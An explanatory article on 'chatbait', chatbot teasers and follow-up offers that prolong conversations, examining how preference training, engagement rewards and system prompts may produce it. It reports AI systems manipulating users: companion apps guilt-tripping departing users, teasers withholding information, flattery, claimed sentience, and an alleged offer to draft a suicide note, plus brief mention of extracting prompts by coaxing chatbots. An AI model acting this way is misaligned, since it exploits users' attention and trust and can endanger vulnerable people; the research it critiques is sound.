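# Chatbait: how chatbots use follow-up offers and teasers to keep people talking

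## What chatbait is and where the word came from

Chatbait is a question, offer or teaser from a chatbot that serves more to prolong the conversation than to help the user. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude often end an answer by proposing what to do next. Some of these proposals save the user time, but others make the user send another message to get something they didn't need or that the answer should have included. The word came into use in September 2025, when the journalist Lila Shroff published "Chatbait Is Taking Over the Internet" in The Atlantic.

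Shroff had asked ChatGPT for help with a migraine. ChatGPT offered a five-minute routine, then a two-minute version, and finally a one-minute "hack", though someone with a migraine would presumably want the quickest remedy first.

Shroff found the habit stronger in ChatGPT than in Gemini or Claude. The article also cites OpenAI's public archive of answers that its older and newer models gave to the same prompts, where the offers of further help appeared in the newer answers. This comparison is stronger evidence than an anecdote because the prompts stay the same while the model changes, but a company's own archive isn't a sample of everyday use. In another exchange, ChatGPT offered Shroff a link to a Spotify playlist, which it couldn't make. Shroff also described AI characters on Meta's Instagram that sent the first message.

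All of this is one reporter's experience. Shroff did not count how often ChatGPT ended an answer this way or how often users welcomed the offer, so the article shows that the behaviour exists but gives little evidence of how common it is. The Atlantic has a corporate partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI says it does not seek to hold people's attention.

### The word

No use of "chatbait" in this sense from before September 2025 has turned up, but the compound is obvious enough that someone may well have coined it earlier. An entry drawn from Wiktionary, *"-bait" meaning in English*, describes the suffix as internet slang that forms nouns for acts of manipulation meant to get a particular response.

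The word spread quickly. NextDraft's newsletter item *All Talk and No Trousers* shared Shroff's article within days, and Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* summarised it on 28 September 2025. In March 2026, when ChatGPT's teasers drew complaints, MediaCat UK used the word without explanation in the headline *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*. People on AI forums also called the behaviour "engagement bait", as in the post *Engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon*.

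The word's meaning broadened as it spread. In the Tom's Guide explainer *Chatbait is the new clickbait*, Amanda Caswell applies it to the way AI systems "nudge you into deeper or longer conversations". Her examples include offers to write a step-by-step guide and to draft a reply. But someone who has just asked what an awkward letter means may want a draft reply. Under such a broad definition, almost any closing offer (a proposal of further work at the end of an answer) counts as chatbait, whether it is good or bad.

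The meaning of "clickbait" had already broadened in the same way. The Phrase Finder's *Click bait* traces that word to a 1999 issue of Network Magazine. In 2014 Ben Smith, then the editor of BuzzFeed, still defined it narrowly as a headline that is dishonest about its article. It has since become a general insult for anything shallow or attention-seeking.

Another reason to define chatbait by what it does for the user is that a closing line can waste a user's time without anyone at the company having planned it. Caswell calls chatbait an "engagement strategy", and the suffix "-bait" suggests a manipulator. Both imply intent, which is a separate question from the effect on the user.

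### The curiosity gap

Clickbait exploits curiosity. *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) proposed that curiosity is a kind of deprivation, which arises when a person perceives a gap in their own knowledge. On this account, people are comfortable not knowing most things, and feel deprived only when something draws their attention to a particular thing they don't know. Loewenstein also wanted a theory that would explain why curiosity is intense, passes quickly, goes with impulsive behaviour, and tends to disappoint once satisfied.

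Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, put a later version of the idea into mathematical form. An information gap, in their definition, is a question that a person is aware of while being uncertain between possible answers. The desire for the answer, D, is the difference between how well off the person expects to be after learning it and how well off the person is without it:

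D = Σ p(A) × U(after learning A) − U(now)

The sum runs over the possible answers A, p(A) is the probability the person assigns to each, and U is the person's utility, which depends on their beliefs and how much attention each one gets. An answer can be worth having because it improves a decision, because it is pleasant to think about, or because it closes the gap. A teaser, a closing line that hints at valuable information but withholds it until the user asks, can work through the last motive alone, just by raising a new question in the user's mind.

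Golman and colleagues tested parts of the model in five online experiments with 2,361 participants. In some, people could find out the answer to a riddle, and in others, how they had done on a test. The information had no practical use, but people were keener to get it when the question seemed more important and when the gap in their knowledge had opened more recently. A teaser meets both conditions, since it usually mentions something at stake and the user reads it seconds before deciding whether to reply. Nobody in these experiments was talking to a chatbot, so applying the results to teasers is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

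Headline writers use small grammatical tricks to make readers curious about missing information. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, a paper on clickbait, describes forward references, which are words that point to something the reader cannot see yet. In one of its examples, "Why You've Never Heard of This Top Travel Destination", the word "this" refers to a particular place that the headline doesn't name. The sentence "There is one mistake that almost everyone makes here" has the same effect at the end of a chatbot's answer.

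Withholding more information does not always attract more clicks. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (2025) analysed 8,977 headline experiments from Upworthy, a site known for headlines that withhold information. More concrete headlines got more clicks in some conditions and fewer in others, which implies that an intermediate level of concreteness works best. A very vague headline gives readers nothing to be curious about, and a very concrete one gives away the answer. If the same holds for chatbots, an effective teaser would be specific about its topic but withhold one detail.

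Chatbait differs from clickbait because the text it promises usually doesn't exist yet. A clickbait headline links to a finished article, so readers who suspect the headline is dishonest can compare the two. A chatbot that offers a one-minute migraine hack usually writes it only after the user says yes. It can nearly always write something that fits the description, whether or not the result helps with a migraine. Sometimes it can't provide anything at all, as with the Spotify link.

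A headline also has to be short, so it must leave out most of the story. A chatbot has room to add another sentence to its answer, so the format doesn't force it to withhold what its closing line teases.

The difference also matters for remedies. According to The Phrase Finder, Facebook announced in August 2014 that it would demote clickbait in its news feed, using the time readers spent on the linked page to identify it. Readers who felt cheated presumably left at once. It is hard to see how this method would work for chatbots, because successful chatbait would lengthen a conversation, and so does a long task that the user is happy to work through.

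### Telling a hook from a helpful next step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an email asking the landlord to repair a broken boiler. The chatbot writes a decent email. What comes after it could take any of these forms:

| Kind | What the chatbot might write |
|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "When did the boiler stop working? I've left a space for the date." |
| Useful closing offer | "If you hear nothing back, I can draft a formal complaint. I'd need to know where you live, because the rules differ." |
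| Unneeded offer | "Would you like me to turn this email into a checklist?" |
| Teaser | "There's one sentence that gets landlords to act within a day, and most tenants leave it out. Want to see it?" |
| Unprompted message | Two days later, with no request from the user: "Still thinking about your cold flat! How did it go?" |

A workable way to identify chatbait is to check whether the user needed the information or work offered, whether the chatbot could have provided it immediately, and whether the chatbot can provide it at all.

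The clarifying question is useful because the email needs a date that only the user knows. The offer of a formal complaint is also reasonable. The tenant may need one, but only if the email goes unanswered, and the chatbot doesn't have all the facts to write it. Adding three paragraphs of legal language below a short email would also get in the way. The chatbot could write the checklist, but the user doesn't need it because a single email has no steps to tick off. Offering it is mild chatbait, and a user who ignores the offer has only had to read one extra line.

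The teaser promises a sentence that makes landlords act. If such a sentence exists, the chatbot should have put it in the email. Otherwise, the chatbot will have to make one up when the user says yes.

Unprompted messages don't follow an answer, so they need a slightly different test, which is whether the user asked to hear from the chatbot. One sample line in Tom's Guide offers to check back tomorrow with an update. A user who accepts has asked for the message, so sending it is a service, provided that the product can actually do so. The message about the cold flat can't be justified this way, because the user didn't ask for it.

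Research on engagement hooks gives some support to asking whether the chatbot could have given the information at once. Engagement hooks are a wider class that includes any tactic that extends a conversation or encourages return visits beyond what the user asked for. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable patterns in AI conversations, instructs a judge to look for such hooks. The judge's list includes "cliffhangers", which covers "deliberately withholding information that could be given at once". It also covers more than closing lines, including remarks that make users feel guilty for having been away and invitations to return that have no concrete task attached. The message about the cold flat is closer to those than to a cliffhanger.

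Some of ChatGPT's offers in Shroff's exchange are easier to defend than others. Offering the five-minute routine might be reasonable, since not everyone who asks about a migraine wants exercises, and an offer lets them choose. The two-minute version is harder to defend, and the one-minute hack harder still. If a minute is enough, ChatGPT could have described the shorter method in its first answer, in about as many words as it used to advertise it. The offer of a playlist link can't be defended, because ChatGPT could not provide one.

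The test has two limits. If chatbots gave everything at once, their answers would get much longer, so it is only fair to expect this for things that fit in a sentence or two. The more serious limit is that the test depends on what the user was trying to do, which the wording of the closing line does not reveal. The checklist that is useless to a tenant with one email could be just what a tenant moving house needs. A researcher who counts every "Would you like me to...?" therefore also needs to look at the request and the answer to find out how many of these offers are chatbait.

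### How chatbait differs from sycophancy

Chatbait is easily confused with sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI described a sycophantic model as "overly flattering or agreeable" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which concerns an update to its model GPT-4o, broadens the description to include validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

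Sycophancy is a fault in how a model treats the user's views and feelings, and it can run through a whole answer. Chatbait gives the user a reason to continue the conversation. Either can occur without the other. Suppose the tenant had written the email and asked for an opinion. A chatbot could reply that the draft is rude, far too long and likely to annoy the landlord, then add that one phrase in it could cost the tenant the deposit, without saying which. That answer is blunt but ends in a teaser. Another chatbot could flatter the tenant without using a teaser, by calling the same bad draft superb, advising the tenant to send it unchanged, and ending the answer there.

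Flattery and chatbait can occur together, as when a chatbot praises a user's draft email and offers to write five more like it. But removing one would not by itself remove the other, so a model trained not to flatter people could still end its replies with teasers.

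## How training and business goals could produce it: the debate up to summer 2025

A chatbot can learn to end its answers with an offer even if nobody asked for that. The habit may come from preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate more highly. A company can also reward a chatbot for keeping people talking, or instruct it to end with a question. There is evidence of each in at least one product, but much less evidence about which of them produced ChatGPT's closing offers.

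### How preference training works

Preference training starts from a model that has already learned to predict text and has practised on examples of good answers. The developer has this model write two or more answers to the same request and asks people which they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, r. In a common version, the gap between two scores sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

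P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. But the reward model only approximates what people like, and a chatbot can stumble on odd answers that it overrates. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. In the exact solution, the trained model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. When β is small, a small difference in reward has a large effect on behaviour.

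An example with invented numbers shows how a slight preference, which raters might not notice in themselves, could make closing offers much more common. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that are identical except that one ends with an offer, and they choose the one with the offer 55 times in 100. The offer looks attentive, and it doesn't burden the raters because they won't be continuing the conversation. The gap in reward is then ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If the starting model ends 10% of its answers with an offer and β is 0.05, the fully trained model does so in 86% of them. It is not publicly known whether ChatGPT's raters have such a preference.

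### Rewarding replies

Engagement optimization, in which a developer trains or designs a product to raise measures of use, makes the incentive explicit. In its simplest form, it adds a term to the reward:

reward = quality + w × probability that the user replies

The weight w sets how much a reply counts relative to quality. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a complete answer has a quality of 1.0 and 30% of users reply to it. A teasing answer, which holds something back, has a quality of only 0.9, but 50% of users reply. The complete answer scores 1.0 + 0.3w and the teasing one 0.9 + 0.5w, so the teasing answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.5. The last column below assumes that the starting model teases in 10% of its answers and that β is 0.05, as before.

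| w | Reward for the complete answer | Reward for the teasing answer | Teasing answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 10% |
| 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 45% |

Teasers become more common well before they earn a higher reward than complete answers. At a weight of 0.3, the complete answer still scores higher, but the model uses teasers about three times as often as it would if the developer trained it on quality alone.

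Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, tried something close to this on its own users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on records of the app's conversations. In the simplest version, a chatbot's message counted as engaging if the user replied to it. For each turn, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the app showed the user the one the reward model scored highest. The company didn't retrain the chatbot.

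The researchers also tried predicting whether the user would press the button for a different reply, and then combined the two goals. They gave each version to a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared it with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
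| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, with more training data and different settings, conversations grew by up to 70%. The experiment is good evidence that a company can lengthen conversations by selecting responses that users are likely to reply to, even with a small reward model and no change to the chatbot. Selecting only for replies produced the longest conversations but did the least to bring people back, which suggests that these are separate goals, though critics of chatbots tend to conflate them. The margin of error on each retention figure is about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12% and 25% is probably real.

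Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked and whether they returned. They did not report how often the winning replies ended in a question or a teaser, so the longer conversations may have come from better storytelling. People also open Chai's app to be entertained, so they may want long conversations.

A later experiment at Meta had the opposite effect on closing questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages users would give a heart emoji. They then trained versions of the chatbot with a reward that weighted helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3 and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and included a penalty for drift. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the highest weight on hearts raised their rate by 28%, from a base of about one message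 in a thousand, and lowered the helpfulness score by 16%.

The heart-trained versions asked about half as many closing questions as the original. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version that gave hearts the most weight, and that version sometimes kept saying goodbye to a user who hadn't left. This happened because people tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so the reward model had learned to associate farewells with hearts. Meta had picked the heart partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week.

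Training on users' reactions doesn't always produce chatbait, because the result depends on what people are doing when they react. People often send a heart when they're ending a conversation, whereas replying always continues it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update accidentally changed ChatGPT's manner, and users soon complained of absurd flattery. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

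OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May. It trains its models on many reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the weight given to each signal affects how the models behave. The update combined several changes, including to memory and the freshness of the data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part".

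Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass, and it released the model because the users liked it. On the Sunday night, it changed the model's instructions as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases, even when the measurements look good.

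OpenAI's account lists "usage patterns" among the things it compares in such user tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that by April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI tested a handful of candidate models on users, and the one that stood out, known internally as HH, became the update. According to four employees, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

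A company can optimize for engagement without putting it in the training reward. Chai's app picked the most engaging of four replies. A company that chooses among finished models partly by return visits does something similar on a larger scale, and will favour whichever of the models' habits bring people back, even if no one has identified them.

The same investigation has the most direct evidence linking the episode to chatbait. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH before its release and, according to one member, found it "too eager to keep the conversation going" as well as too flattering. The first complaint could refer to closing offers or equally to a gushing manner. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions offers or questions at the end of answers. The episode shows that user approval can push a model into sycophancy despite a company's checks, but it remains unclear whether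 closing offers arose in the same way. It would be odd for users to reward a teaser with a thumbs-up, since they wouldn't yet have received what it promised.

GPT-4o kept some devoted users after the rollback. When OpenAI said it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from people who found its successor cold, though only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day.

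### Systrom's complaint and OpenAI's answer

In May 2025, Instagram co-founder Kevin Systrom accused some AI companies of trying to "juice engagement", as consumer apps had done before them. Speaking at a StartupGrind event, he complained that a chatbot would answer a question and then add "another little question" to get another from the user, NDTV reported. He called this an intentional feature, meant to inflate figures such as time spent and daily users. OpenAI replied that its model often lacks the information for a good answer and may ask for "clarification or more details".

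That wording comes from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave. The version then in force told the model to weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of asking, and noted that trivial questions may waste the user's time. Under these rules, the model should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would improve the result. A question at the end of an answer can therefore be a proper clarifying question.

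But the reply answers only part of the complaint. Systrom was objecting to questions that follow an answer and seek another prompt, and the model needs more information for only some of those. OpenAI's own examples of good behaviour include other kinds. When asked for popular colleges in Rochester, the model is supposed to assume the city in New York, list some, then offer more information about any of them and ask the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. That last request clears up an ambiguity, but the offer of more information is just a closing offer, though a fairly harmless one. The rules treated such offers as ordinary good manners, which could have taught the model to make them even if OpenAI had no plan to raise usage.

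Systrom's argument also has a gap. In the quoted remarks, he infers the reason for a chatbot's behavior from the behavior itself, which would look the same if it were a by-product of training.

OpenAI went further in August in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. But in the same statement, OpenAI said it watched whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because that showed ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to.

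Chai's results suggest that the two positions are compatible, since what lengthens a conversation most isn't what best brings people back. But selecting for replies alone raised Chai's return visits by 12%, so a company that ignores time spent and watches return visits still has a reason to favour hooks, though a weaker one. Return visits are also a doubtful measure of usefulness, because people come back to flattering chatbots as well as useful ones, as HH had shown a few months earlier.

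### Leaked instructions about closing questions

Companies can also influence closing lines through the system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's system prompt, so the evidence consists of leaks, which people obtain by coaxing the chatbot into revealing its instructions. A chatbot can make up a convincing prompt, so a leak needs other evidence to support it.

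A leaked GPT-4o prompt from just after the rollback, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub as *openai-chatgpt4o-20250506* (2025), contains the line "Ask a general, single-sentence follow-up question when natural." The next line limits the model to one such question unless the user requests more. The leaked text may not be accurate, because the person who extracted it first received a generic response and then a made-up version. But its opening lines about being warm, honest and free of flattery match text that the software developer Simon Willison had published a week earlier, when he compared leaked prompts from before and after OpenAI's stopgap. An OpenAI employee had confirmed that the company changed the prompt then.

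If the leak is genuine, the prompt that told ChatGPT to stop flattering people also told it to keep asking them questions, so some of its closing questions were there by design. The word "general" also doesn't fit OpenAI's reply to Systrom, since a clarifying question has to be specific, like asking the tenant when the boiler stopped working. OpenAI's motive isn't clear from the instruction. It may have wanted more conversation, or it may have been restraining a model that already asked too many questions.

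Three months later, an alleged leaked prompt for GPT-5 gave the opposite instruction. The text, dated 7 August 2025 and reproduced in Dejan's *GPT-5 System Prompt*, told the model not to end with "opt-in questions or hedging closers" and banned phrases including "would you like me to" and "if you want, I can". According to TechBriefly (2025), it also told the model to take the next step if it was obvious, and to put any necessary clarifying question at the start. Commenters on the forum Hacker News doubted that the text was real, and OpenAI did not confirm it.

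If the ban was genuine, OpenAI saw closing offers as a fault and tried to remove them. It would also suggest that training had made the habit too strong for an instruction to stop, since Shroff was still getting these offers from ChatGPT that September, though OpenAI could have changed the prompt in the meantime.

### What the companies stand to gain

In July 2025 Business Insider reported on a Meta project to train customisable chatbots to message people first, following up on earlier conversations. Alignerr, the data-labelling firm involved, called it "Project Omni" in its guidelines and wrote that it would provide value for users and help "to improve re-engagement and user retention", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*. In one sample message, a film-loving character wishes the user a harmonious day, asks about new favourite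 soundtracks and offers recommendations for a film night.

Meta confirmed the test to TechCrunch, whose report appears in BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*. A chatbot could write first only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent at least five messages in that time. It would stop if the user ignored the first follow-up. These limits would prevent the worst pestering, but the user still hadn't asked for the message. The project is clearer evidence of intent than anything in the dispute over ChatGPT because its purpose is in writing, but it involves a different company and a different kind of hook, so it can't show what OpenAI intended.

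The business reasons also differ. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it profits directly from the time people spend in its apps. Engadget also cites Meta's forecast of $2 billion to $3 billion from generative AI in 2025, and up to $1.4 trillion by 2035, as a reason to keep people chatting. The forecast is weaker evidence than it looks because much of that money, perhaps most, was to come from companies that host Meta's Llama models, as BusinessGhana notes. The advertising motive grew stronger that autumn, when Meta linked people's conversations with its AI to its advertising business. An expert cited in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025) expected that chatbots designed to keep people talking would come next.

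In its August statement, OpenAI described a subscription business in which people would want to keep paying for ChatGPT because it helped them. A subscriber who sends ten extra messages pays nothing more and uses more computing power, so teasers would make OpenAI money only if they kept people subscribed or brought them back. OpenAI did want people to come back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees in October 2025 that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that users weren't connecting with the new, safer model. The message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users before the end of the year.

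## Whether hooks prolong conversations, and what harm they may do

Chai's experiment showed that a company can lengthen conversations by selecting replies, but it did not show which sentences in those replies kept people talking. The best evidence about particular sentences comes from companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend, partner or confidant. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) recorded how these apps respond when a user says goodbye, then tested the same responses on more than 3,300 adults.

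Goodbyes are a good place to test whether hooks prolong conversations, because the user has just said they want to stop, so any further conversation is probably more than they intended. In three sets of chatbot records, 11% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell. The share was higher in longer conversations and exceeded half in some of the longest.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The researchers audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then send a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two researchers sorted them by hand.

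On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used some form of emotional manipulation. PolyBuzz (59%) and Talkie (57%) did it most, followed by Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The definition of manipulation was broad. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a human friend might say without anyone calling it manipulative.

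Flourish's result shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them. It doesn't show that the other companies wrote these lines on purpose, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behavior comes from optimization, developers' instructions or fine-tuning. Optimization alone doesn't easily explain Chai's result, since Chai had reported success in selecting replies for engagement two years earlier, yet had the lowest rate of the five.

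### What each tactic did

In the main experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion chatbot running on GPT-4. The software then told them to choose and send a farewell. Jessie answered with a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or carry on for up to ten minutes. They earned a little extra for staying, but didn't know this in advance.

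The table shows what people did after Jessie's reply. The audit column gives each tactic's share of the manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, appeared in 3% of these replies and wasn't in the experiment.

| Jessie's reply | Share in the audit | Messages sent | Seconds spent | Words written |
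|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out: there is "one more thing" to say | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond: complains of not getting an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

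All five tactics increased all three measures. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times in activity after the goodbye, comes from message counts in the fear-of-missing-out group. It is so large partly because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost nothing. In absolute terms, the most effective line gained about three and a half messages of roughly five words each, and less than a minute and a half of conversation.

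That line, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," is also the closest to a teaser, because Jessie withheld the thing until the user replied. In a sample of 50 conversations in which users replied to this line, all of them showed curiosity, often with a question such as "Sure what is it?" Only 4% showed any annoyance, compared with 33% for the message with the grabbed arm.

The teaser, unlike the plain goodbye, left the conversation open, so people may have replied partly because it was their turn to speak. The experiment had no group that received an ordinary offer, such as a summary of the conversation, which would also have left it open. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from withholding something.

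### Curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment

After the conversation, participants rated how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the reply's effect on how long people stayed was due to a feeling. This involved testing whether the reply raised the feeling and whether people who felt it more also stayed longer.

Curiosity helped to explain the teaser's effect on all three measures. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words for every tactic, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people replying quickly and then leaving. Guilt did not explain any of the effects, though 15 minutes is hardly long enough to feel guilty about leaving someone. Enjoyment did not explain them either. This matters for the charge of manipulation, because it would be hard to object if people had stayed for fun.

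A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared only the teaser and the plain goodbye, after either five or 15 minutes of conversation. The teaser worked equally well after short and long conversations. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but did not change enjoyment.

However, curiosity seems to explain only a small part of why people kept talking. In this second experiment, it accounted for six or seven extra seconds and about 0.3 extra messages. If the teaser's total effect was about as large as in the first experiment, that is less than a tenth of it. The questionnaire may have measured curiosity badly, since people had to recall a brief feeling. Politeness may also have kept people talking. Across all the tactics, 43% of the people who kept talking answered courteously, and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave.

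The last experiment tested how these lines might harm a company. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated the app. They were much more inclined to give up the app and warn others about it when the chatbot grabbed the user's arm or sounded needy. The teaser had neither effect, although people still rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. A company that watched only its usage figures and complaints would therefore find little wrong with teasers.

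### Why an offer of a cheat sheet is different

De Freitas and colleagues studied companions rather than assistants such as ChatGPT because companies sell companions as relationships. People who feel they owe a companion like Jessie a proper goodbye may feel no such obligation to an assistant that has just fixed their spreadsheet, so they can close the window.

An assistant's closing offer also usually follows an answer rather than a goodbye. Suppose a student asks ChatGPT to explain the French past tenses, and it offers a one-page cheat sheet. The student hasn't said they want to leave, and may well want the cheat sheet. If they say yes, the conversation gets longer, but that alone doesn't show that the offer was against their interests. They also know what they would get, whereas Jessie's line gave no clue to what the "one more thing" was.

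The result probably applies best to teasers, because they rely on curiosity rather than friendship, and the teaser worked after only five minutes with Jessie. But nobody in these experiments was using an assistant for a task, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown.

### What very long conversations contain

An extra minute with Jessie is harmless. The more serious worry is about people who talk to a chatbot for weeks and lose touch with reality. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. One of the 19 had died by suicide. Of the messages whose model was identified, 81% involved GPT-4o.

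The researchers drew up 28 labels for things that users and chatbots say, such as expressing romantic interest or implying that the chatbot is sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash applied the labels, and the researchers checked 560 of its decisions by hand. None of the labels covers closing offers or teasers, so the study concerns hooks in the wider sense. One quoted message combines chatbait with flattery, though. In it, the chatbot asks whether to "explore this idea more deeply" and adds that it could be huge for AI research and philosophy.

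To find out which messages came before long stretches of conversation, Moore and colleagues fitted a regression for each label:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × label + β₂ × fraction completed + error

"Label" is 1 if the message has the label and 0 otherwise. "Fraction completed" is how far through the conversation the message comes. Because the outcome is a logarithm, e^β₁ is the ratio of the number of messages that follow a labelled message to the number that follow an unlabelled one at the same relative point. If β₁ is 0.7, for example, about twice as many messages follow the labelled one.

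The rest of the conversation was, on average, more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient. These two labels were among Gemini's more reliable ones. In the hand check, people agreed with 11 of its 12 findings of romantic interest by the chatbot and 13 of its 14 findings of claimed sentience. They agreed with only five of 14 findings that the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, a label that was also associated with longer conversations.

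It is tempting to read this as proof that declarations of love keep people talking, but the regression can't show that. If a conversation has L messages in total and a fraction f is complete, the number remaining is L × (1 − f), so:

log(messages remaining) = log L + log(1 − f)

After the regression adjusts for f, the remaining variation comes mostly from L, the length of the whole conversation. β₁ therefore mainly measures whether labelled messages occur in longer conversations. For example, a 1,000-message conversation full of romance has 500 messages left at its halfway point, while a 20-message conversation about tax has ten. The regression would associate romance with a fiftyfold difference in remaining messages, even if the first user was lonely and would have talked just as long about gardening.

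The regression also doesn't adjust for differences between users, and two of the 19 supplied almost half the messages. If either was both romantic and talkative, that user alone could account for much of the pattern.

The choice of participants is a further problem, because everyone in the study had reported harm and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. Someone who received a declaration of love from a chatbot and ended the chat unharmed would not have been in the sample. The study therefore can't show how often such messages lead to long conversations or to harm. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and call for research that could establish causes. But they also write in their conclusion that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations, which goes further than the evidence.

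### The Raine and Brooks cases

Individual cases can't settle the question of cause either, but they show what an offer or promise can look like when the user is in danger. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, filed that August, that ChatGPT offered to help write a suicide note.

An offer to draft something is the most ordinary closing offer. If the allegation is true, a habit of proposing the next piece of work could help explain what happened, though that is a guess. The harm would come from what ChatGPT offered, whether or not the offer prolonged the conversation.

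On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve and said its priority was to make sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In its formal response that November, the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that Raine had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

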